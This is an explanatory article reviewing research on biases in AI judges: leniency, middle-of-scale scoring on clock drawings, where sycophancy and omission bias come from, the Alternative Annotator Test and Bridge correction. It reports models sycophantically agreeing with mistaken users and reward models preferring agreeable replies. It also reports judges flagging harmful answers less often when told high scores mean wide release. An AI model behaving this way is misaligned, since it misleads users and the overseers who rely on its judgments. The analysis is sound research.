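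The largest change came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers under the neutral prompt but only 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores meant wide release. This was the most extreme of many comparisons, so it probably overstates the effect. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of answers flagged fell by an average of about 3 percentage points across two sets of harmful requests, but their detailed results imply a drop of about 1.6 points, with 2.7 on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. On WildGuard, the judges flagged fewer answers in 16 comparisons, more in 13 and the same share in 7, which is about what we would expect if the added sentence had no effect there.

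Any leniency is therefore small. Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words that would show it was considering the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. The search may not have worked as intended, because the list included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which would be expected to appear occasionally in reasoning about dangerous chemicals.

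No people judged these answers, so the experiment can't show whether models soften more or less than people do. But its results make it risky to generalize from GPT-5-mini's lack of response to a 20-cent bonus.

### Generosity without a bonus

Raters can be generous without any cue. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500, about 500 large American companies, on a five-point scale. About 60% got the middle rating, "meets expectations", and hardly any got the two lowest. Even when the prompt defined the lowest rating as the worst fifth, the model gave it to only one person (0.2%). Managers' ratings of employees in published company data show the same pattern, but the people rated are different, so we can't tell whether the model's or the managers' ratings are more inflated.

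GPT-5-mini did better when it had something to compare. When it rated job applications five at a time on a scale that defined each level as a fifth, it put close to a fifth of them at each level. It also distributed its ratings of crowd workers evenly on that scale, even when it rated one worker at a time, because it had the average and the spread. On the scale that ran from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave 56.5% of the same workers the middle rating.

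*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, found that two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were among the few stricter judges. Models aren't always lenient, though. All seven models that marked student data science projects were harsher than the teaching assistants.

### Clock drawings and the middle of the scale

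Moving a rating toward the average is right when the rater has little evidence, as the crowd workers did, but it is harder to justify when the rater can see the whole piece of work. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* using the clock drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a scorer rates it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Poor drawings can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers took 597 drawings from an American study of older people, about 100 for each score.

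GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. Any imperfect rater would do some of this, because a mistake on a drawing with the lowest or highest score can only go toward the middle. GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0% of all drawings, compared with 25.6% for a vision model that the researchers had trained on such drawings.

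Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can give extreme scores but holds back, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. But these numbers could equally mean that GPT-5 can't tell the two apart the way the human scorers did. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, which suggests that its cutoff for a 5 had differed from the scorers'. At the bottom of the scale, the errors look more like reluctance. GPT-5 almost never gave a 0 to a drawing that deserved a 1, and the examples raised its accuracy on the 0s only from 35% to 41%. It may also have taken "not recognizable as a clock" more literally than the scorers did. Removing the medical terms from the prompt made the overall errors larger, so caution about medical judgments probably isn't the cause.

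GPT-5's typical errors matter less for screening than they seem to. The study counts a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, so scoring a drawing 1 instead of 0, or 4 instead of 5, doesn't change the result. The other models' errors often did change it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, Claude Sonnet 4 to 69% and GPT-5.4 to 55%. Screening with these models would send many healthy people for further tests.

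The study doesn't show whether clinicians would do better, because it describes the reference scores only as assigned by humans and includes no second set of human scores for the same drawings. It treats the reference scores as correct even if the people who gave them also avoided the ends of the scale. If clinicians scored the drawings again without seeing the first scores, their mistakes on drawings first scored 0 or 5 would show how much of the models' bunching is unusual.

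## Where a bias shared by people and models comes from

Even if clinicians rescored the clock drawings and avoided the ends of the scale as often as GPT-5 did, we wouldn't know why GPT-5 does it. It might have learned caution from human writing, from the people who rated its answers during training, or from its developers' guidelines. The cause might also have nothing to do with people. These explanations make different predictions, and researchers have tested some of them, mostly on two other biases, agreeing with a user who is wrong and recommending inaction in a moral dilemma.

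### Four possible sources

A bias can enter a chatbot at any of three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human text. In post-training, developers teach it to behave like an assistant, using example answers, ratings from people or other models, and written guidelines. Companies and users then add their own instructions.

| Possible source | What it predicts | What would count against it |
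| --- | --- | --- |
| Human text in pretraining | The model has the bias before post-training | The pretrained model answers competently and lacks the bias |
| Human choices in preference data | Raters favor the cue, and the bias grows as training pursues their approval | Raters don't favor the cue, or this training leaves the bias unchanged |
| Instructions that reward deference | New instructions change the bias while everything else stays the same | The bias is the same under opposite instructions |
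| A cause with no human counterpart | The model reacts to details that people ignore | People react to the same details just as strongly |

Several sources can contribute to the same bias, so a single result rarely eliminates one of them.

### How much do people reward agreement?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these labels correctly predicted which answer the worker had chosen in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

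Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favored truthful answers.

Some of that preference for agreement is justified, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. When one answer agreed more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena votes, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

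The collections differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters are usually judging responses to their own views, while the HH-RLHF workers only imagined that they had written the questions. People may like agreement more when the answer agrees with them, but this is only a guess, because the collections also contain different questions and answers.

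Training on rewards can magnify a weak preference like this one. With $\beta = 5$, a reward model that reproduced a 59% preference exactly would lead the trained model to write the more agreeable of two equally good answers about six times as often as the other. If the bias comes from preference data, we should therefore expect it to be stronger in models than in people. The formula only covers answers that the model writes, though, and its habit of agreeing may not carry over when it judges answers that others wrote.

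### People and a reward model on the same misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also had people and a reward model judge the same answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to each. One reply convincingly agreed with the mistaken user, one briefly corrected the mistake, and one corrected it and explained why. The reward model, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, scored the agreeable reply above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

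Crowd workers compared only the agreeable reply with the explained correction. They too usually chose the correction and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The model may have inherited this weakness from its raters, or people and the model may have lacked the same knowledge. The workers couldn't look anything up, and Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave them of being true. Raters who don't know the truth must rely on how convincing a reply sounds, so people and a model could fail on the same questions without either having learned from the other. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have well-informed people label the training pairs and check whether a reward model trained on those labels still prefers agreeable replies when the questions are hard.

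The comparison was also harder for the model than for people. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeable replies and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. Replies chosen this way probably score better with reward models than with people. The Claude 2 reward model had also learned from both human and AI judgments, so some of its preferences may not come from people.

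### Before and after post-training

Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, when Claude 2 learned to earn high scores from the reward model. Claude 2 more often adjusted its feedback to the user's opinion of a text, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining or the training on example answers must have contributed.

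When Sharma and colleagues instead used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 sampled answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or adopt the user's wrong answers. The preference-data explanation predicts that sycophancy rises as answers score higher, but this happened only for some forms of sycophancy and one method of training.

The most informative before-and-after comparison comes from moral dilemmas. People often show omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as judging harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas, including whether to report unethical practices or allow assisted suicide. According to Dolan (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*,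 2025), four models from 2024 recommended inaction more often than 285 Americans did. The models also leaned toward answering "no", but the people did not.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of this second bias. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call.

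A bias toward "no" can look like omission bias. For example, a model might say "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether to leave to help, and 20% of the time when asked whether to stay. The first question alone suggests that it usually prefers not to act. But it rejects staying 80% of the time, so it favors helping in 60% of cases across the two wordings. Researchers therefore need both wordings to tell the two biases apart. In a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, the models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

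Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. These results count against human text as the source of the two biases, and Centaur's result also counts against the idea that a model becomes biased by learning to imitate people.

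Post-training combines example answers, preference ratings and safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them introduced the biases. Maier, one of the researchers, attributes them to training on what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary those judgments separately.

Second, a pretrained model may give nearly random answers because it has not been trained to follow instructions. If 80% of its answers were coin flips, a true bias of 30 points would show up as only 6. Post-training could then reveal an existing bias by removing the noise, rather than create a new one. Centaur makes this explanation less likely because it should answer such questions competently, but its extra training could also have removed a bias that the pretrained model had.

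*From Fallback to Frontline* compares pretrained and post-trained versions of Mistral's Ministral 3, a family of small models. Post-training cut the random variation in the models' estimates by a factor of about ten but generally increased their average error.

### Instructions that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meant rubric for a model judge can teach sycophancy. They picked 20 of 3,602 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed most likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

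The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, with a judge that followed each rubric, and again with a judge that followed a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the 20 values wrongly agreed with users on 39.9% of test questions, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite values and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000, and was positive for all 20 values.

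So instructions can cause sycophancy without any human rater preferring it, at least in a small model. The effect was modest even though the researchers had looked for the worst values, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. Even with the rubrics, people are still part of the explanation, because Claude Opus presumably learned from human writing or human ratings that being supportive involves agreeing.

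Instructions also affect finished models. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model choose less sycophantic answers by putting a user's request for truthful replies before the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the opposite effect when they put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. Wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

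Without any profile, the 14 models' rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. The companies probably trained them on much the same public text, so pretraining can't easily explain differences this large. The tendency to agree may still come from that text, but post-training seems to determine how much of it remains.

### Details that only models react to

Some biases, such as Baize's tendency to choose whichever answer came second, have no obvious human counterpart. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices can change when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". That relabeling seems unlikely to change many people's minds about a moral dilemma.

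According to *A moral Turing test*, GPT-3.5's moral judgments changed with the framing of a scenario much as people's did, and possibly more. If a model also changes its judgment when only the labels change, part of that resemblance may be a coincidence, because people may be responding to what the framing implies while the model responds to almost any change of wording. Researchers could check by rewording each scenario in ways that don't change people's answers. If the model's judgments shift as much under those changes as under the framing, its framing effect isn't evidence that it learned the bias from people.

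### Two kinds of error

*From Fallback to Frontline* offers a way to organize these causes. The study asks people and models to estimate what share of a group, such as women, would call an online comment toxic. It splits the bias in an estimate $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\hat f = f^* + b_{\text{repr}} + b_{\text{proc}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $f^*$ is the true share and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The representation error $b_{\text{repr}}$ comes from a wrong picture of who belongs to the group. The processing error $b_{\text{proc}}$ comes from how the annotator turns that picture into a number.

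Take a group with two equally large communities. In one, 80% of people find a comment toxic, and in the other 40% do, so the true share is 60%. An annotator who thinks the first community makes up only a quarter of the group will estimate 50%, a representation error of −10 points. If he also subtracts 10 points because the comment doesn't bother him personally, his total error is −20 points. Squared errors show how much worse this is:

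$$(b_{\text{repr}} + b_{\text{proc}})^2 = b_{\text{repr}}^2 + b_{\text{proc}}^2 + 2\,b_{\text{repr}}\,b_{\text{proc}}$$

The two errors alone contribute $100 + 100$, and the last term adds another 200 because the errors have the same sign. If the second error had been +10, the two would have canceled.

The researchers argue that the errors often align in people because the same social life shapes whom they know and how they react. In a model, pretraining mostly shapes the picture, while post-training and the prompt shape how the model turns that picture into an answer, so the errors are less likely to align. Their data fit this account. People's estimates got worse when they judged on behalf of another gender, especially when women estimated men's views, while the model's error stayed about the same. People also underestimated how many would find a comment toxic, while some models overestimated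 it.

In these terms, a bias from human text would mostly be a representation error, and a bias from rubrics or preference training would mostly be a processing error. A bound in the study's appendix helps to tell them apart:

$$b_{\text{repr}}^2 \leq V \cdot \chi^2$$

$V$ measures how much the communities within the group differ on an item, and $\chi^2$ measures how wrong the annotator is about their sizes. If 60% of both communities found the comment toxic, $V$ would be zero, and misjudging their sizes could not cause an error. An error on an item where the communities do not differ must therefore come from processing, as long as the annotator hasn't imagined a community that doesn't exist.

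The study doesn't measure errors in representation and processing separately. It varied the prompt while keeping the model fixed, which should affect only processing, and found that a more detailed prompt could even reverse the direction of the model's error. But its comparison of different models can't isolate representation, because everything about their training differed. Estimating a group's opinion is also a different task from choosing the better answer.

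### What happens inside a biased judge

Xu and colleagues looked for the bias inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer uses. The researchers recorded these states for an answer with and without a cue, in cases where the cue had lowered the score, and estimated a typical direction $v$ in which the cue moved the hidden state. They then changed the state at one layer themselves:

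$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$, a clean answer received the kind of score that the cue would have caused, and with a negative $\alpha$, an answer with the cue received close to its original score. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the state and the score changed as a result. As they acknowledge, it shows only that the direction is enough to produce biased scores, which the model may normally produce in some other way.

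The researchers also ran the steering tests with each cue's direction replaced by another cue's. The other cue's direction had less than half the effect of the cue's own, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. The model's reactions to different cues therefore seem partly separate, which counts somewhat against the explanation that it learned one general lesson, such as deferring to other people's opinions. The shared part might be such a lesson, or only a general tendency to lower the score, since the steering tests used unfavorable cues.

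This analysis locates a bias in a finished model but doesn't show when in training the bias arose. Xu and colleagues compare the judges' stronger reaction to unfavorable cues with people's negativity bias, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the judges learned it from people. A useful next step would be to look for the same directions in a pretrained model and its post-trained version. If the pretrained model already had a direction for "most reviewers disliked this" and steering along it lowered the model's scores, human text would be the more likely source of the bias.

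The hidden states also helped predict which answers a judge would treat unfairly. On three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions, a simple predictor ranked an unfairly marked-down answer above a fairly scored one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that saw only the text reached 63%. Part of that gap may be because the text-only model wasn't trained for the task. Still, the gap suggests that which items sway a judge depends partly on the judge and not only on the text.

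### Do the same items sway people and models?

In the Queneau experiment, the human label made the rule-breaking lipogram more acceptable to models but not to people. This suggests that models don't simply copy people, because if they did, the same items should sway both.

But the human shift for a single exercise has a standard error of about 13 points, and when two sets of measurements are noisy, the correlation between them shrinks:

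$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

$R_h$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and model shifts, meaning the share of the variation between items that is real. If the true human shifts vary by about 10 points between exercises and the standard error is 13 points, then $R_h = 10^2/(10^2+13^2) \approx 0.37$. With a reliability of 0.7 for the models, even a perfect match between people and models would give a correlation of only about 0.5. Thirty exercises would then give a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 200 people per exercise and condition, or 2,400 participants judging five pairs each under two sets of labels.

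If the mismatch holds up in a larger sample, the models aren't reproducing these readers' verdicts item by item. They may still have learned a general preference for human writing from people and apply it more rigidly. A person who sees a clear rule may ignore the label, while a model may let the label influence how it applies the rule. The people who wrote the training text or rated the answers may also differ from the well-educated readers in the experiment.

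People and models may fail on the same items because they lack the same knowledge, so a match on individual items wouldn't prove that the models inherited the bias from people either.

Reward models are the most likely to inherit bias from people, because developers typically train them on human choices. Yet the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority on many individual pairs, so a mismatch between human and model answers proves little about whether the model inherited its bias.

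## Whether agreement with human raters justifies replacing them

Researchers usually approve an AI judge because its verdicts agree with people's. Agreement is good evidence that a judge is accurate when people's mistakes are random, but when most people make the same mistake, a judge can score higher by making it too.

### When the more accurate judge agrees less

Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair has a fake citation. The answer with the citation is better in 50 pairs. The raters pick it in those 50 and in 20 of the others, so they are right in 80 of the 100 pairs. The table compares three judges.

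| Judge | Agrees with people | Picks the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies people exactly | 100% | 80% |
| Falls for 10 of the 20 citations that fool people | 90% | 90% |
| Is always right | 80% | 100% |

Ranking these judges by agreement with the human raters puts the worst judge first, because it copies the raters' answers. Cohen's kappa has the same problem, since it is 1 for the copy and 0.6 for the judge that is always right.

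If people are right in a share $h$ of the pairs, and the judge is right in a share $w$ of the pairs that people get wrong, then

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = (1-h)(1-2w)$$

With $h = 0.8$, agreement can overstate or understate a judge's accuracy by up to 20 points. If the judge's mistakes were independent of people's, a more accurate judge would always agree with people more often, provided people are right more than half the time. Agreement is therefore a sensible measure in many tasks, but it is misleading when a cue sways people and judges in the same direction.

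### How the Alternative Annotator Test works

An agreement rate also has no obvious pass mark, because human raters disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, under which an AI judge may replace human raters if it represents the group about as well as a member of the group does.

The test needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. Say the raters are Ana, Ben and Carla. The researchers leave Ana out and count, for each item, how many of the other two agreed with the judge and how many agreed with Ana. If Ben, Carla and the judge chose the first answer and Ana chose the second, the judge did better than Ana on that item. For numerical ratings, the researchers compare how far the judge's rating and Ana's rating are from the others' ratings.

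Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and $\rho^h$ the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: \rho^f \leq \rho^h - \varepsilon \qquad H_1: \rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

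Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 20 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 85 items ($\rho^f = 0.85$), and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 80 ($\rho^h = 0.80$). With a margin of 0.1, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the judge wins against Ana. Without the margin, the p-value would be about 0.2, and the judge's five-item lead could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeat the comparison for Ben and Carla, correct the p-values for multiple testing, and approve the judge if it wins against at least half of the human raters.

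Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight datasets, and 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, which is the task most like the planted-cue experiments. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about color, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

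A judge can pass the test by matching people's scoring habits. In a dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave similarly lopsided scores and was the one that passed on consistency, even though its ratings over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Mistral's scores were mostly right if nearly all the summaries really were consistent, but if people scored too generously, it passed by doing the same. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare scores more weight, which would make such a pass harder to get but wouldn't show whether people's high scores were deserved.

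### Could the test detect a shared bias?

The test can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the people it is compared with. Calderon and colleagues assume that correct labels are unavailable and use the annotators' collective verdict as a substitute. They prove that the best possible judge by their measure always gives the majority's verdict or, for numerical ratings, the average.

If Ana, Ben and Carla all fall for the same 20 fake citations, whoever is left out matches the other two on all 100 pairs, while a judge that is always right matches them on only 80. That judge fails the test even with the 0.2 margin for experts, and a judge that copies the raters passes.

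People rarely make identical mistakes, so suppose instead that each rater independently picks the worse answer in 40% of the pairs where it has the fake citation, which is still 20 mistakes per person on average. The judge that is always right now passes, because the majority is usually right. But a judge that always picks the cited answer may pass too. On average, it represents the other two raters better than the left-out person on about 5 pairs and worse on about 11, and they tie on the rest, so the gap between $\rho^h$ and $\rho^f$ is only 0.06. This judge would usually fail with the margin for crowd workers but would almost always pass with the margin for experts, even though it is right in only 50 pairs and people are right in 80. So the test can also approve a judge that is much more biased than the human raters.

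Choosing different annotators would solve this. If the three raters could look up the citations, they would reject the fake ones, and the judge that always picks the cited answer would fail by a wide margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible. When only one expert is available, they suggest treating that expert's labels as correct and testing whether the model or less qualified annotators match them more closely. This test could expose a bias shared by the model and the less qualified annotators, as long as the expert doesn't have it.

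*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, proposes a test for data in which different people label different items, but the test has the same limitation. For each item, it draws three human labels, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement of the whole panel changes. By default, a judge passes if the data show that agreement falls by less than a tenth of people's disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the data must show that the mixed panel's true agreement is above 0.56.

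With step-by-step prompts, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. In 49 of those 71, replacing a person with the model raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a model is better than another annotator from the same pool. That may often be true, but a model would also raise agreement if it followed the annotators' shared bias more consistently than they do.

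They have some evidence that passing is correlated with accuracy. One of their datasets contains photographs with known correct labels, and the average person labels 94% of them correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, no cue misled people about these photographs, so the result doesn't show whether the correlation holds when a cue does mislead them.

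Omar and colleagues also simulated a shared bias by giving each item a tempting wrong label that both people and the judge tended to pick when they made an error. Judges that made more errors than people still passed the test less than 5% of the time. But even the least accurate simulated people gave the correct label at least half the time, so the majority was seldom wrong. The simulation therefore doesn't cover cases where most people fall for the same fake citation. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with its annotators.

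### Correcting a judge towards people

Instead of accepting or rejecting a judge, researchers can correct its verdicts. The Bridge method of Maia Polo and colleagues assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying preference, but that some features of the answers affect the judge differently. For a choice between two answers, a simplified version of the model is

$$z_{\text{judge}} = a\,z_{\text{people}} + g\,x$$

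Here $z$ is the log-odds that a rater picks the first answer, and $x$ records a feature. For instance, $x$ is 1 if only the first answer has a citation and 0 if neither does. $a$ measures whether the judge's preferences are generally stronger or weaker than people's, and $g$ measures how much further the feature pushes the judge than it pushes people. The full model allows many features at once and covers ties and rating scales.

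To fit the model, the researchers first estimate how likely the judge is to give each possible verdict, either from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or by running it many times. They convert these probabilities to $z_{\text{judge}}$ and use a regression to find the $a$ and $g$ that best predict a set of human verdicts. Turning the equation around gives the correction:

$$\hat z_{\text{people}} = \frac{z_{\text{judge}} - g\,x}{a}$$

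Correcting an AI judge's verdicts takes only a small set of human labels and no access to the judge's inner workings. In tests with six judges on two collections of human ratings, the corrected verdicts agreed with people more often, and their probabilities were closer to how often people made each choice. Correcting only the general strength of the judge's preferences, with no features in the correction model, was enough to help.

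Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a fake citation, and people choose that one 62% of the time. The table shows what the correction does to three judges with $a = 1$.

| Judge | Chooses the cited answer before correction | $g$ | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceeds the human bias | 80% | 0.90 | 62% |
| Matches it | 62% | 0 | 62% |
| Avoids it | 51% | −0.45 | 62% |

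The correction gives every judge the human bias, including the one that had almost none. In the second row, testing whether $g$ is zero would reveal no problem, because $g$ measures only the difference between the judge and people.

Maia Polo and colleagues argue that when the goal is to agree with people, researchers should correct the judge relative to human preferences instead of trying to remove all its biases. Without its citation bias, the judge in the second row would choose the cited answer 50% of the time, which is 12 points away from the human rate.

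### Correcting a judge towards the truth

The argument against evaluating AI judges by how well they match human raters is that people often want a rater to tell them something they don't already know. A prediction of which answer other patients would like doesn't help a patient who asks which of two answers about a drug is correct. If people's ratings are wrong in a predictable way, an AI judge that copies them only repeats the same mistakes at lower cost.

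The Bridge equations could serve this purpose too if researchers fitted them to verified labels instead of ordinary human verdicts. The coefficient $g$ would then measure how far a citation moves the judge away from the correct verdict, and the correction would move the first judge in the table from 80% to 50%. The same regression could also correct the human raters.

Verified labels are expensive, though, and for many questions they don't exist. No one can look up whether a poem is moving or whether a reply to a grieving friend has the right tone. On such questions, "correcting towards the truth" may just mean replacing readers' taste with the researchers'.

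| Use of the ratings | Suitable standard |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting which chatbot answer users will prefer | The preferences of those users |
| Checking medical or legal answers | Verified correctness |
| Estimating how many members of a group find a comment offensive | The judgments of that group |
| Ranking job applicants | Evidence of ability, with the same verdict whatever the name |
| Training a chatbot | Verified correctness for factual claims, users' preferences for tone and layout |

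Human preferences also vary between groups. Omar and colleagues tested AI judges of chatbot safety against a pool of annotators from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed against every group separately. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed against Latinx annotators. Developers who want a judge to represent users therefore have to decide which groups of users it should represent.

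### What a planted cue adds

In the example of the 100 pairs, agreement couldn't show that the copying judge was biased, but a planted cue can. Suppose people and both judges pick the better answer in all 100 pairs when the citations are missing. Adding the citations then raises the share of choices that go to the cited answer from 50% to 70% for both people and the judge that copies them, but leaves the always-right judge at 50%. The 20-point shift shows that the copying judge is biased and that people share the bias.

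Planting the cue also reveals rare problems. If only 2% of ordinary pairs contain a fake citation, a judge that gets all of them wrong loses at most 2 points of agreement. With 100 test items and an agreement rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so that loss would be too small to detect.

In bias experiments, researchers find only the biases they think to test for. Comparing an AI judge with human raters on ordinary material can reveal other biases, if the humans don't share them. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants write feedback on 90 answers by programming students. Three researchers and a language model then scored the feedback. The researchers rated o1's feedback above the teaching assistants' on average, but the model rated its own feedback higher still. Chen and colleagues attribute this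 to self-preference. A planted label naming the feedback's writer would help to check that, because the model might just prefer the style of its own writing.

### When a judge's scores train another model

A weakness that hardly affects agreement can matter a great deal once the judge's scores train another model. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a fake citation, and such a citation raises an answer's score by $\delta$ without otherwise changing the answer's quality. Training of strength $\beta$ makes these answers $e^{\beta\delta}$ times as likely relative to the others, so their share afterwards is

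$$\frac{0.01\,e^{\beta\delta}}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^{\beta\delta}}$$

This is about 17% when $\beta\delta = 3$ and 60% when $\beta\delta = 5$. A test of 100 ordinary answers before training would have included about one fake citation, so a judge could pass it easily and still have this weakness. The agreement score measures the judge's performance on the old answers, but training steers the model towards answers that the judge overrates.

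If people don't share the judge's bias, their agreement with the judge will fall as fake citations spread, warning developers. If they do share it, agreement may stay high and people may even prefer the new model. Developers would then have to look up the citations in the new answers to find out what had happened.
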